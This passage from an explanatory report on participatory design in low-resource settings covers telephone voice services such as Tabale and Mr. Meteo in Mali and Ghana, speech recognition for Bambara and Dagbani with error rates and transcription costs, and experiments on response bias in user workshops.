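- The NGO worker keeps a list of farmers with their phone numbers and languages, records the invitation in each language and starts the calls.
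- The farmer answers the phone, listens and presses a key for yes, no or don't know yet. A farmer who wants to hear the message again can ring back.
- A technician keeps the system running.

The developers also drew a storyboard that users could follow and correct, and technical diagrams for the programmers. Then they sorted the requirements by priority, using a common four-level scheme (must, should, could and won't).

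| Priority | Requirement for Tabale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Store each farmer's number and preferred language | The farmers have no common language |
| Must | Record a message in several languages and send it to many phones at the push of a button | Separate calls take too much time |
| Should | Let farmers reply and leave a message that the NGO can retrieve | The organiser needs to know who is coming |
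| Could | Let farmers phone in later | Some will miss the call |
| Won't | Depend on the internet to reach farmers | The villages have no internet |
| Won't | Use text messages | Many farmers cannot read |

In November 2012 Tangara and a colleague tested a prototype with five farmers from near Tominian. Callers chose a language on their first call, and the system saved the choice so that they wouldn't have to make it again. Anyone who pressed the wrong key was therefore stuck with the wrong language. The developers had not thought of this, but people new to voice menus soon ran into it. The team planned a way to reset the choice and improved the prototype in response to this and other comments.

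Tangara chose the problem, and the farmers had an influence only once there was something to test. Most of the time saved was also Sahel Eco's. Bon and colleagues saw no serious conflict between Sahel Eco's goals and the farmers', which seems fair for a service that invites people to meetings. The farmers' late involvement would matter much more if the service collected debts.

Sahel Eco used Tabale for nearly two years. The specification had noted that the service needed a voice platform connected to the local phone network. In November 2014 the telecom provider discontinued that platform, which ended Tabale even though it still worked and its users still wanted it.

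The sustainability assessment is supposed to catch such weaknesses before launch. The team draws a diagram of everyone the service depends on, including the phone company, and what each gives and receives. It estimates the amounts, checks that nobody would lose by taking part, and repeats the calculation with fewer customers or higher prices. The assessment can reveal that a company has little reason to continue, but it does not bind the company to stay.

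### A talking box for village services

The researchers' later services run on the Kasadaka ("talking box" in several languages of northern Ghana), a small computer that can be kept in the village or at a radio station and needs only an ordinary mobile network connection. In *Affordable Voice Services to Bridge the Digital Divide*, Baart, Bon and colleagues (2019) derive its design from what the team learned on its field visits.

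| What the team found | What the platform had to do | How the Kasadaka does it |
|---|---|---|
| Many people cannot read, and news travels by word of mouth | Speak and listen | It answers phone calls and plays recordings |
| No speech software existed for the local languages | Work without such software | Local speakers record phrases, and callers press keys |
| People have simple phones and little money | Require no new device | Callers ring a local number |
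| Electricity and internet are unreliable or missing | Use little power and run offline | It consists of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, and a plug-in modem |
| There are few programmers | Let other people build and change services | They assemble menus, messages and recordings from ready-made blocks |

The Kasadaka's hardware costs about $70, but each box can handle only one call at a time. This was enough for a prototype that taught people in Tanzania about albinism, but not for a service covering the whole country. Baart and colleagues mention Viamo, a company that runs voice services in many African countries and can take very many calls at once. A central system like Viamo's is better for sending one message to a whole country. The Kasadaka suits services that only one district wants, which Baart and colleagues think are too expensive to provide through such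 large systems.

The ready-made blocks also affect who can make decisions later. Adama Tessougué runs Radio Sikidolo, a station in southern Mali whose village reporters phone in news and announcements. After about an hour's training, Tessougué could change the station's voice service and add a Bambara version without help. This meant that Tessougué could reword a menu without asking anyone in Amsterdam. However, the test involved one person, who already edited audio for a living, and the station would still need a programmer for functions that the blocks do not cover.

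### From a village discussion to Mr. Meteo

Mr. Meteo is a telephone weather service in northern Ghana. It began with a workshop in the town of Walewale, where researchers from Amsterdam and from Ghana's University for Development Studies discussed how information services could help with food and water. The participants included specialists in irrigation, animal science, microfinance and gender. They then went to Guabuliga, a community of about 2,000 people who live off livestock and rain-fed crops, and continued the discussion with 50 to 60 residents.

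The researchers explained in general terms that they could send people information. The residents asked for climate information because the climate was no longer what they were used to. The residents chose the subject, but the researchers had already decided what kind of help to offer. Dittoh and colleagues report that they built the service because other communities kept raising the subject too.

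The team then learned from field visits and interviews, including some at an agricultural research institute in Tamale, that the internet was slow or absent in the villages, while radio and mobile phones worked well. Ghana already had usable forecasts, but they appeared online or on television, in English. The team chose interactive voice response, a telephone service that plays recorded speech and can respond to key presses.

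The must-haves were local languages, regular updates, storm alerts and a source of forecasts. Temperature and wind speed were should-haves, and subscriptions and short-range radio broadcasts were could-haves. Storm alerts fit badly with the rest of the design because farmers have to call the service to get information, so it cannot warn those who don't call.

A farmer calls a local number and hears a welcome, then the forecast for today and tomorrow in Gurune, the main language around the town of Bolgatanga. There is no menu because everyone who calls that box speaks the same language. The software takes its forecasts from Dark Sky, an online weather service, and plays the recorded phrases that match. It downloads seven days of forecasts at a time so that it can still play them when the internet fails. Setup took about five hours, not counting the recordings.

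In December 2018 the team tried Mr. Meteo with 50 farmers from four communities around Bolgatanga. Cowtribe, a Ghanaian veterinary services company, had arranged to bring the farmers and their animals, which were due for tagging, to one place. All the farmers owned mobile phones, but none used text messages. Some called the number while others listened.

All the farmers liked the service, and about 90 percent said they would use it regularly, though people often praise a product to its makers. Their reservations and requests are probably more informative for a second round of design. A few were reluctant to pay for the call, and some suggested a subscription instead. Others saw little use for forecasts in the middle of the dry season. They also asked for news of disease outbreaks, advice on human and animal health, and information about their children's schooling.

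The pilot also tested the telephone service more than the forecasts. According to Baart and colleagues, the box ran on a power bank without internet and did not yet need the daily connection to a weather source. The farmers could judge whether the voice was clear and the service easy to use, but not whether the forecasts were right. Dittoh and colleagues report no comparison of the forecasts with local rainfall.

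After Guabuliga, organisations took over most of the decisions. The researchers wrote the requirements after asking farmers for their views, Cowtribe arranged who would take part in the pilot, and the interest in expanding the service came from Cowtribe and the research institute. The residents who had suggested the service did not live in any of the four communities that tried it.

W4RA (2016), the research network to which Bon and colleagues belong, describes a five-day workshop in Gourcy, Burkina Faso, for which the organisers had chosen meteorology as the subject from the start. The farmers concluded that they wanted spoken weather information in Mooré on their simple phones. The workshop is good evidence of how to deliver such information, but not of whether weather mattered more to the farmers than, say, seed prices.

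The service that followed also differs from Mr. Meteo. Farmers with a measuring bucket on their land phone in the amount of rain, and others call to hear it. Callers get recent rainfall instead of a forecast, but the data comes from fellow farmers rather than a foreign website, and over the years it builds up into a rainfall record for the region.

### When a project has already made its commitments

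David (2024) applied the same method in much worse conditions for a master's thesis, *Make the bot speak your language*. The thesis was part of Sumbala, a Dutch-funded project for women's cooperatives in Burkina Faso that sell forest products such as honey and shea butter. Two coups in 2022 and continuing violence had made travel dangerous.

David did the context analysis remotely. It drew on an online meeting with some of the cooperatives' leaders, reports from a workshop that Burkinabè women had attended in Ghana, a few questions in a WhatsApp group, and interviews with a radio operator and with Amadou Tangara, the man behind Tabale. David could not interview the women at length because they shared no language and connections were poor, but still compiled a detailed list of the cooperatives' problems. The cooperatives struggled to find customers and set prices, they did not know how much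 each member had in stock, and middlemen diluted their honey. Tangara then helped identify which of these problems technology could ease.

Five ideas came out of this:

- radio advertisements for the cooperatives' products
- a collection of recordings on how to make each product
- a way to ask all members about their stocks or their availability for a meeting
- a web shop for customers in the cities
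- advertisements for Malian farmers who grow artemisia, a plant that people use against malaria

As David describes the method, users look at the ideas and pick one. Here, the choice depended largely on the radio stations, which were partners in Sumbala and had signed an agreement to help the cooperatives with marketing. David therefore wanted an idea that involved radio, and only one of the four for Burkina Faso did. David then combined that idea with the stock survey so that the system could turn the members' stock figures into an announcement.

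This may well have been a good choice. The women had trouble finding customers, and an earlier radio project in Mali, RadioMarché, had helped women sell more. In some regions women were afraid of being judged if they spoke in public, and with a ready-made announcement they wouldn't have to. But the web shop and the recordings were unlikely to be chosen even if the women had preferred them.

David's prototype is a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. A member taps the name of a product and types how much of it she has. She then receives a spoken announcement that she can pass to a radio station. Telegram was free and worked over patchy connections, whereas a dropped phone call would have lost the data. Every member had a phone, but not all had smartphones, and Sumbala had given only one smartphone to each cooperative, which typically had about 30 members. Members without one would have to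 ask somebody else to enter their stocks.

The cooperatives' boards were supposed to register members and products, but David doubted that they had the digital skills and gave this task to Réseau MARP. That made the system easier to design, but it also meant that a cooperative would have to go through an NGO to add a new member.

Insecurity and the language barrier then prevented any workshop where the women could try the prototype. David acknowledges that only users in the field can validate it. Beginners had revealed Tabale's language trap by pressing the wrong keys, but by the end of the thesis no beginner had been able to try the chatbot and reveal any similar problems.

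For the Malian farmers, however, the team chose a solution before anyone had properly assessed their needs. David was already building the chatbot when the artemisia idea came up, and the team decided that the existing design would suit the farmers too, with Bambara in place of Mooré.

David followed all five parts of the method and covered each in the thesis, so the steps alone do not ensure that users make the decisions. But the alternative in 2024 may have been to build nothing, and a prototype can still be useful if the women are free to reject it later. Rejecting it will be harder once the radio stations and the NGO have organised their work around it.

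### Fitting into what people already use

ICT4D 3.0 tells designers how to proceed, but not what kind of design to prefer. Saa-Dittoh (2024), in *From Radio to AI*, fills this gap with a "plug-in principle". Francis Saa-Dittoh, who published the Mr. Meteo study as Francis Dittoh, gives six rules:

1. New technology should improve local ways of communicating, not replace them.
2. It should be narrower in scope than the existing system, because otherwise it may disrupt too much.
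3. Developers must thoroughly understand the existing situation.
4. The community should know and accept the developers, as far as possible.
5. The result should be mostly the local system, with the new technology merged into it.
6. Developers should build systems that others can reuse elsewhere.

Tibaŋsim, which Saa-Dittoh developed in Ghana, follows these rules closely. Someone phones the device and records a message, which it broadcasts over a short distance on FM, so everyone else only has to turn on the radio. Saa-Dittoh's 2026 doctoral thesis, also called *From Radio to AI*, reports interviews with 106 residents of the pilot communities.

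Another design that fits the principle came from students in Amsterdam. Malian radio stations hold polls by giving out two phone numbers, one for yes and one for no. Listeners ring and hang up before anyone answers, which costs them nothing. At the end of the week, the staff count the missed calls. Radio Sikidolo gets about 800 votes in a typical poll. The students' system, BipVote, counts the missed calls automatically, so listeners can keep voting as before.

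The principle protects people from expensive new tools they would have to learn from scratch, but it also tends to preserve whatever is wrong with the existing system. If men control the household radio, a service that uses radio leaves them in control, and a designer who wants to reach women may have to be more disruptive than the second rule allows. The rules also leave open who decides, so a developer could follow all six without giving the community a vote. The closest they come to this is a rule that people should accept the developers.

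### Tracing each requirement back to its source

The seed website shows how easily a finding can be lost during design. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) propose keeping track of findings with an AI Value Map, a table that links what participants said to what a system should do. Their case comes from Los Angeles County, which is not a low-resource setting, but the procedure does not depend on wealth.

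The planned system was a smartphone app that would estimate a house's wildfire risk from photographs and other data. The researchers asked residents about it before training any model. Seven people attended a 90-minute online meeting and filled in a survey, and another 23 completed the survey after watching a recording. They all saw mock-ups of eight screens, with an invented risk score of 72 out of 100.

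The researchers then went through five steps:

1. They looked for related patterns in the survey answers and comments.
2. They grouped these into a "value dimension", such as privacy or fairness across neighbourhoods.
3. They summarised the evidence for it in a short finding.
4. They turned the finding into one or more requirements.
5. They wrote down what might happen if developers ignored each requirement.

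The researchers use privacy as an example. Of the 28 people who answered the question about concerns, 18 chose privacy or data security, and one worried that the app might sell their information to insurance companies. The researchers derived two requirements from these answers. Before anyone uploads a photograph, the app should explain in plain language what happens to the data, and users should be able to see and delete what it has stored. Without these safeguards, people might not upload photographs.

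Some of the map's requirements concern more than the app's screens. Participants thought a fair assessment should take account of neighbouring plots and vacant lots, so the model would have to consider these too. Cost was the most common obstacle to acting on the app's advice, named by 19 of 29 people. Under the map, the app should therefore give the price of each measure and list the free or cheap ones first. The researchers do not recommend the map's nine dimensions as a checklist for other projects.

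The participants had less power than the farmers in Bamako. The researchers had already settled on a photo app, so nobody could propose home inspections or help with clearing brush instead. The researchers also wrote all the requirements and have not yet tested them in a working system. They had started from the January 2025 fires that devastated Altadena and Pacific Palisades, but none of the 30 participants lived in either place.

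The map lets anyone check the designers' work by looking up a finding, seeing which requirement came from it and later asking whether the app meets that requirement. Bon and colleagues' format records requirements in more technical detail, but it has no column for the evidence behind each one. With such a column, somebody might have noticed that a website for seed farmers contradicted what the farmers had said.

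Designers could combine the two approaches, using workshops like those in Bamako to choose the problem and a table like the Value Map to record how it shapes the design. But the table would need a column for other reasons, because the Value Map traces requirements only to participants. David's project used radio partly because of an agreement with the stations, and Telegram partly because it had no budget. If designers recorded such reasons, the women could see which parts of the service reflected their wishes and which they might still want to challenge.

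## What changes when the system must learn a local language?

Services such as Tabale and Mr. Meteo rely on recorded phrases and key presses, which work in any language. But callers can only pick from a menu, so they cannot describe a problem it leaves out. Automatic speech recognition, software that turns speech into text or commands, would let them talk instead. The software has to learn each language from examples, but Dagbani in northern Ghana and Bambara in Mali are low-resource languages, with little recorded or written data.

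### How a model learns a new language

Developers rarely start from nothing. They usually adapt an existing model in five steps:

1. Pretraining. A large laboratory trains a model on untranscribed speech in many languages. In Wav2Vec 2.0, a common model of this kind, the training hides short stretches of sound, and the model has to pick the right one from several candidates. It learns to tell speech sounds apart, but not the words of any language.
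2. Recording. The developers record speakers of the new language, or collect existing recordings such as radio programmes.
3. Transcription. People who can write the language write down what the speakers said.
4. Fine-tuning. The developers train the model further on the recordings and transcripts, adjusting it a little each time so that its output moves closer to the transcript.
5. Testing. They run the model on recordings it has not met before and count the mistakes.

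*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Wav2Vec 2.0 can need as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech. A useful system generally needs far more. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) says most models need several hundred hours.

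The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. Developers line up the model's output with a correct transcript and count the words that the model replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). They then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "it will not rain today" and the model outputs "it will rain today". One of the five words is missing, so the word error rate is (0 + 1 + 0) / 5, or 20 percent, but the forecast now means the opposite. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a higher error rate but almost no harm to the meaning. A model splits *yeremahoronya*, "sovereignty", the last word of a five-word Bambara phrase, into *yerema horonya*. This counts as one replaced word and one added word, so the word error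 rate is (1 + 0 + 1) / 5, or 40 percent, although anyone reading the output aloud would say the phrase correctly. The character error rate, which counts letters and spaces instead of words, is only about 3 percent.

OpenAI's Whisper models, which had not learned Bambara, had word error rates between 107 and 123 percent on it. The rate can exceed 100 percent because added words count as errors. Some of the models' output was in Arabic script.

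### Whose speech the model learns

A model tends to work best on speech that resembles its training recordings, so choices about recording and transcription largely determine whom it will serve. For *Advancing automatic speech recognition for low-resource ghanaian languages*, Wiafe, Abdulai and colleagues (2025) collected the biggest Ghanaian dataset, with more than 5,000 hours of speech, about 1,000 hours each in Akan, Ewe, Dagbani, Dagaare and Ikposo. The team paid 6,724 people by mobile money to describe 1,000 pictures in their own words using an Android app. Google funded the work.

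The pictures determined the topics. The team used software to gather 8,000 pictures from sites such as Pinterest, and local stakeholders picked 1,000 that people could describe in several ways and that mostly suited Ghanaian life. These cover farming and weather, but also romance, mining and immigration. Someone describing a picture of a storm will use weather words, but probably not the ones a farmer would use to ask when to sow.

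In Dagbani, men supplied 874 hours of speech and women 169. The split in Ikposo was almost even (547 and 499), so the imbalance was avoidable. Age was even more uneven, since only eight of the 1,579 Dagbani speakers reported an age above 55. Wiafe and colleagues did not record which dialect each person spoke, and they acknowledge that the data may lean towards dialects with more participants. Without dialect labels, a developer whose model fails in one district cannot easily tell whether dialect is the reason.

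The app also blocked recording when it detected background noise, and the team rejected recordings with long pauses or too many filler words. These rules make training easier, but farmers calling from a market will hesitate and have noise around them.

Even spelling involves a choice about whom the system serves. Many Ghanaians mix English into their speech, and the transcribers mostly spelled English words as they sound in the local language. In Mali, RobotsMali, the Bamako laboratory behind the cost study, keeps French words in French spelling when it transcribes radio. Either rule can work if everyone follows it, but a model trained on little mixed speech will do badly with people who talk that way. Mensah, Wiafe and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* that Akan models often dropped the English parts or wrote them as if they were Akan.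 Geneva Graduate Institute's *Building Inclusive AI from Ghana* (2026) describes a team in Kumasi that is now developing models for mixed speech.

### TiBaLLi's small vocabulary

The TiBaLLi project in northern Ghana avoided many of these difficulties by requiring much less of the model. Saa-Dittoh led the project, which investigated whether AI could help people combine local weather observations with climate information from the internet, and share both in their own language, Dagbani. Saa-Dittoh estimates that Dagbani has about 3.2 million native speakers. A $99,950 grant from the Internet Society Foundation funded the work from November 2022 to May 2024.

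The team used participatory action research, with stakeholder workshops and focus groups. It collected about 4,000 recordings of native speakers saying single words, such as "yes", "no" and the numerals from zero to ten. It trimmed the recordings, evened out their volume and made altered copies to add variety. Then it fine-tuned a Wav2Vec model already trained on more than 1,100 languages. If those 13 words were the whole vocabulary, the model had roughly 300 original examples of each.

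Recordings like these need almost no transcription. When the team asks someone to say "seven", it already knows what the transcript should be, so people who cannot write can contribute as much as anyone else.

The vocabulary could help callers who struggle with a phone keypad, although the keypad already has ten digits and two of them can stand for yes and no. The first testers of Tabale had trouble with keys, but they could presumably have said the name of a language easily. Spoken numerals would also let a farmer report the rainfall in a measuring bucket, which farmers in Burkina Faso already do by phone. Saa-Dittoh planned to build the recogniser into Tibaŋsim and Mr. Meteo.

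Such a service has to be very accurate, because mistakes add up over a call. If a model recognised 95 percent of words correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three of a caller's one-word answers right about 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If the service repeated each answer and asked the caller to confirm it, it would catch most of the errors, but the call would take longer.

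*TiBaLLi* (Saa-Dittoh, Bon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dagbani speech recogniser that gives communities web-based information on a particular subject, and explains how the team used what they learned from the communities to build it. Saa-Dittoh's doctoral thesis reports field trials of the earlier services but presents TiBaLLi as a step "into the future". So TiBaLLi is probably better evidence that a small team can adapt a model to Dagbani than that the model helps farmers.

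The communities decided less than the name "participatory action research" suggests. The grant description already specified the research question, the method, weather as the subject and a limited vocabulary. Residents of Guabuliga and other communities had asked for climate information years before, so the choice of weather was not arbitrary. But the idea of speech recognition came from the researchers.

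Capacity4dev's *About the Tiballi project* (2023) announced that the project would crowd-source its vocabulary from rural communities. This could give villagers real influence over the weather terms, because they know which local expression means a false start to the rains. There is little to decide about yes, no and the numerals, since almost any phone service needs them. The plan also included interviews and workshops where villagers would judge whether the weather messages were relevant. On Delgado and colleagues' scale, most of this is consultation, with some collaboration where villagers supply the expressions.

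A related experiment could give speakers more control over the words. Schuringa (2025), in *Energy-efficient phonetic matching for spoken words of rare languages in low-resource environments*, used Dagbani recordings from Saa-Dittoh without any fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

1. An English speech model turns each Dagbani word into a rough spelling, which need not make sense to a human reader.
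2. The program simplifies the spelling by treating similar sounds as the same.
3. It compares the result with the simplified spellings of stored words and picks the closest.

Schuringa calls the results promising. With this method, villagers could add a word just by recording it, without waiting for someone to retrain the model.

### The labour of writing down Bambara

A caller who wants to describe a sick cow needs a system that recognises ordinary speech. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025) describes RobotsMali's attempt to provide the data for one. Local facilitators recorded 612 hours of spontaneous Bambara from 512 people, who talked about familiar topics such as farming, health and food. After the team removed silences and unusable sound, about 423 hours remained. People have corrected the transcripts of 159 of those hours.

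The speakers came from Bamako and four places within 300 kilometres of it. The team kept to the south to limit the variety of accents, and it discouraged speakers from using French. It acknowledges that a representative collection would include French and a wider range of accents, but it wanted uniform data to simplify training. Cultural and security constraints also prevented it from balancing the numbers of men and women.

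Transcription was the slow part. In the cost study, Diarra and colleagues followed ten transcribers for 25 working days as they corrected a speech model's drafts. Each hour of audio took about 36 hours of work at home, where power cuts and poor internet slowed the transcribers, and 30 hours under observation in a laboratory. A professional transcribing an hour of English typically needs three to six hours, even without a draft to correct.

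The main reason seems to be that hardly anyone writes Bambara regularly, because Malian schools teach in French. Nine of the ten transcribers answered a survey. All nine had been to university, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years. The transcribers had to match the sounds of various dialects to a script they seldom used.

Better draft transcripts make correction much faster. After RobotsMali improved its model, the team corrected transcripts for 45 hours of audio in about 800 hours, or 17 hours of work per hour of speech, though some of the speedup may have come from practice. At 17 to 36 hours of work per hour of speech, transcribing 100 hours would take one person roughly one to two years.

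Low literacy also affects who has a say in the result. Any Bambara speaker can contribute a recording, but only the few who write the language can check a transcript, so university graduates end up deciding how farmers' speech is written.

### Radio speech and native listeners

RobotsMali also tried a messier source: recordings from Malian broadcasters, with music, interruptions and plenty of French. *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau* ("media's gift" in a mix of Bambara and French; Diarra, Kamaté and colleagues, 2025) describes one clip in which a speaker gives a phone number in Bambara and then repeats it in French. The transcribers wrote such numbers as digits to save time, so two different sequences of sounds looked identical in the transcripts. Because of this and other inconsistencies, the models' error rates seldom fell below 70 percent until the team made the transcripts more uniform.

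The team then compared two versions of the same model, one fine-tuned on 33 hours of radio and the other on 98 hours of the cleaner recordings. On a mixed set of radio, street interviews and readings from books, the radio version had a higher word error rate, 39 percent against 36, but the native speakers who judged the results preferred its output. It was better at handling names, hesitations, French words and people talking over each other, all of which are common in conversation.

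This is a good reason to let users judge a recogniser rather than rely on the error rate alone. It is weaker evidence that 33 hours of radio are better than 98 hours of clean speech. The test had only 45 clips, totalling three minutes, and a third of them came from the radio collection, which probably favoured the radio version. Even that version received only 59.5 of 135 possible points.

The radio version did much worse on formal speech. Diallo and colleagues tested both versions on a reading of Mali's constitution, and the radio version had an error rate of 61 percent, compared with 49 percent for the cleaner version. Training on radio had increased the model's error rate on this task. A later version trained on both collections had lower error rates than either on both tests (32 percent on the mixed set and 48 percent on the constitution). A team that can afford only one kind of recording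 has to decide which users to favour, and for a village phone service, radio speech is probably closer to what callers would say.

### Accuracy in 2026

The reading of the constitution is the first standard test for Bambara. In February 2026, Diallo and colleagues published results for 37 models on an hour of studio recordings by one male speaker. A RobotsMali model had the lowest word error rate, 46.76 percent. Size did not make up for a lack of Bambara data. A RobotsMali model with 114 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had an error rate of 48 percent, while a Meta model with 7 billion parameters had an error rate of 63 percent.

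The paper concludes that Bambara speech recognition is not ready for use, since voice assistants normally need an error rate below 15 percent. That conclusion is hard to dispute for dictation or legal transcripts. But some of the errors are only misplaced spaces, as with *yeremahoronya*, and the lowest character error rate was 13 percent. A farmer's call would have worse sound than a studio recording but simpler words than a constitution, so the test is weak evidence of how a narrow phone service would perform.

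Ghanaian languages have gained several open models this year. *DONDO* (Azunre, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) released models for 27 language varieties, trained mainly on recorded readings of religious texts. Such recordings exist for many languages and come with carefully checked transcripts. One model, which covers English and ten languages of northern Ghana, did slightly better on Dagbani than a Dagbani-only model. Alhassan's *KASA-42* extended that model to 42 Ghanaian language varieties and taught it to identify which one a person is speaking. That would help a service with callers from several language groups, since DONDO's users have to specify the language first.

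| Model | Language | Recordings in the test | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DONDO, northern Ghana version | Dagbani | Readings of religious texts | 12% | Azunre and colleagues |
| KASA-42 | Dagbani | Books of the Bible left out of training | 25% | Alhassan |
| An earlier Dagbani model | Dagbani | Speech about young people's health | 56% | Moore and colleagues |
| RobotsMali, trained on clean speech and radio | Bambara | Malian radio | 37% | Diarra and colleagues |
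| RobotsMali, lowest error rate on this test | Bambara | The constitution | 47% | Diallo and colleagues |

The rows alone do not show how much harder one kind of speech is than another, because both the models and the tests differ. The Dagbani model that had a 56 percent error rate on health had a 75 percent error rate on the Bible recordings in the same study. Alhassan provides a cleaner comparison for Kusaal, another northern language, where the same model's error rate rose from 30 to 38 percent when the Bible recordings came from a different source. Neither DONDO's figure nor KASA-42's shows how the model would handle a conversation.

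Moore and colleagues measured the remaining gap more directly by fine-tuning a compact model on about 90,000 Bible samples in Twi (a form of Akan), Dagbani and Ewe, then testing it on speech about young people's health. The error rate fell from 109 to 65 percent in Ewe, but only from 99 to 88 percent in Dagbani. They conclude that a shortage of recordings on the subject, rather than the model or computing power, limits performance in these languages. They did not train on such recordings, so they haven't shown how much doing so would help.

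Their health app, KasaHealth, which runs on other models, also has a problem that more recordings may not solve. Some English medical terms have no local equivalent, and people often discuss sex in euphemisms that no manual contains. Of the 50 people who tried the app, 92 percent would recommend it, but someone still has to choose its words, and young people are better placed to do that than engineers or Bible translators.

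### One need or many

In Akan, even speech models that had learned from a large general collection did poorly on an unfamiliar subject. Mensah and colleagues tested seven models on four kinds of speech. One model, which had learned from about ten hours of short phrases about financial services, had an error rate of about 10 percent on such phrases and more than 90 percent on everything else. Models that had learned from 100 hours of the University of Ghana's picture descriptions had error rates of roughly 30 to 40 percent on similar descriptions, but at least 86 percent on the financial phrases.

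For a community that knows what it wants, this favours collecting a small set of recordings for that purpose. The financial phrases lasted less than five seconds each and were probably easier than free conversation, but most of what people say to a phone service is easier too. At RobotsMali's pace, transcribing ten hours of speech would take 170 to 360 hours of work, which a modest project can manage. A service that uses only a dozen words, as in TiBaLLi, needs almost no transcription.

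The drawback of a small vocabulary is that it limits callers to the subjects the designers anticipated. For example, the farmers who tried Dittoh and colleagues' Mr. Meteo asked for information well beyond the weather. A recogniser limited to yes, no and the numerals could let them choose other subjects from a menu, but it could not help a caller whose question was not on the menu. Adding a subject that needs new words also requires new recordings.

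General collections have already been used for purposes that a weather workshop would not have suggested. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes how developers used the University of Ghana's transcribed Akan recordings to train a basic model as a starting point for recognising impaired speech. *MGhana-ST* (2026) adds English translations to some of the Ewe recordings for work on speech translation. People with impaired speech are a small minority in any village and would be unlikely to win a vote on which service to build first, so a general collection can help people whom a local majority would leave out.

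The two approaches work best in sequence. Azunre and colleagues offer DONDO as a base that others can fine-tune on their own recordings, so a farmers' organisation could start with a general model and add its own members' words, accents and background noise. The organisation would not need anyone to agree on what the general model is for. It would still inherit that model's gaps, so if the base recordings lack older women's voices, the organisation should deliberately record them.

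Errors that are easy to miss need attention too. Mensah and colleagues found that Whisper models tended to turn unfamiliar Akan words into fluent but wrong ones, while Wav2Vec models produced obvious fragments. For example, Whisper turned the biblical name *Nebukadnezar* into *Neburankan*, and Wav2Vec turned it into *NebukaX*. A reader would probably question the second. A caller who cannot read has no way to check the transcript, so a service should say what it has recognised before acting on it.

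Speakers can also build general collections themselves, without waiting for a project about weather or health. *Building Voice AI for Dagbani* (Planet Wikimedia, 2026) describes a February 2026 workshop in Tamale, held by the Dagbani Wikimedians User Group, where participants learned to contribute to Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of speech. This gives Dagbani speakers more control than describing pictures that somebody else has chosen. But the participants worked on written sentences, so the farmers who most need a voice service are probably the least likely to take part.

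Most African languages have neither option yet. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* presents more than 11,000 hours of speech, but it covers 21 languages and only about 1,250 hours are transcribed. CLEAR Global, a language-access non-profit, estimates that current data and investment are unlikely to be enough for most of Africa's more than 2,300 languages. For years, many of their speakers may have only speech recognition built from a few dozen words recorded for a single service.

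## Do workshops show what people want?

Developers depend on what people tell them, whether they are choosing a few dozen words for a recogniser or a whole new service. Even if the right people attend a workshop, their answers may not match what they want. Response bias is the tendency of participants to say what they think the person asking wants to hear. They are not necessarily being dishonest, because they often hope the project will succeed and lose nothing by praising it.

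### Identical videos in Bangalore

*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this bias in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India. An interviewer showed each participant the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She said one phone used "my new player", although both used the same software.

The researchers varied the interviewer and the type of participant. One interviewer was a white foreigner who had spent about a month in the city, and the other was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood. The participants were men, either auto rickshaw drivers who earned $5 to $10 a day or students at an elite scientific institute. The drivers spoke little English, so the foreigner questioned them with the local interviewer as her translator.

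In a second experiment, the researchers made one video obviously worse by lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. The interviewer either said that the worse video used her player or didn't claim either player as hers. Each row of the table covers 50 men.

| Videos | Interviewer | Participants | Chose the interviewer's video | Chose the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
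| Identical | Foreign, with translator | Drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Identical | Local | Drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Identical | Foreign | Students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Identical | Local | Students | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Interviewer's is worse | Foreign, with translator | Drivers | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Interviewer's is worse | Local | Drivers | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Interviewer's is worse | Foreign | Students | 10 | 38 | 2 |
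| One is worse, nobody claims it | Foreign or local | Drivers | 4 (the worse video) | 38 | 8 |
| One is worse, nobody claims it | Foreign | Students | 1 (the worse video) | 47 | 2 |

When the two videos were identical, 103 men preferred the interviewer's and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Among drivers who met the foreigner and her translator, the ratio was 5 to 1. More than half of the drivers chose the worse video when the foreigner said it was hers, compared with 4 of 50 when nobody claimed it. A team that sent only the foreigner might have concluded that drivers liked the worse player, while one that sent only the local interviewer would have concluded the opposite.

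Some of the men praised the frame rate or the colours of one of two identical videos, and Dell and colleagues think they believed what they said. The interviewer had asked everyone for an honest opinion. So a workshop leader cannot remove the bias by asking for honesty, or by trusting only the answers that come with good reasons.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the foreign interviewer from that of the translator. The gap between the foreign and local interviewers could have been due to chance in the first experiment, and it was only just statistically significant in the second. Results may also differ elsewhere. Earlier research in rural Kenya found that people distrusted interviewers from outside. The stakes were also low. A farmer has more reason to think hard about a weather service, which can affect a harvest, than about a music video.

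Some evidence suggests that such effects are smaller than people fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a study by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the researchers' hypothesis did not change the results. But those participants were answering surveys, without an inventor beside them. In Bangalore, the inventor's presence probably mattered more than any guess participants made about her hypothesis.

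### What Mr. Meteo's praise can show

All 50 farmers who tried the weather service Mr. Meteo praised it, and about 90 percent said they would use it regularly. A similar share said they were willing and able to make the calls. Much of the feedback came from a group discussion, which favoured praise because farmers could hear each other's answers.

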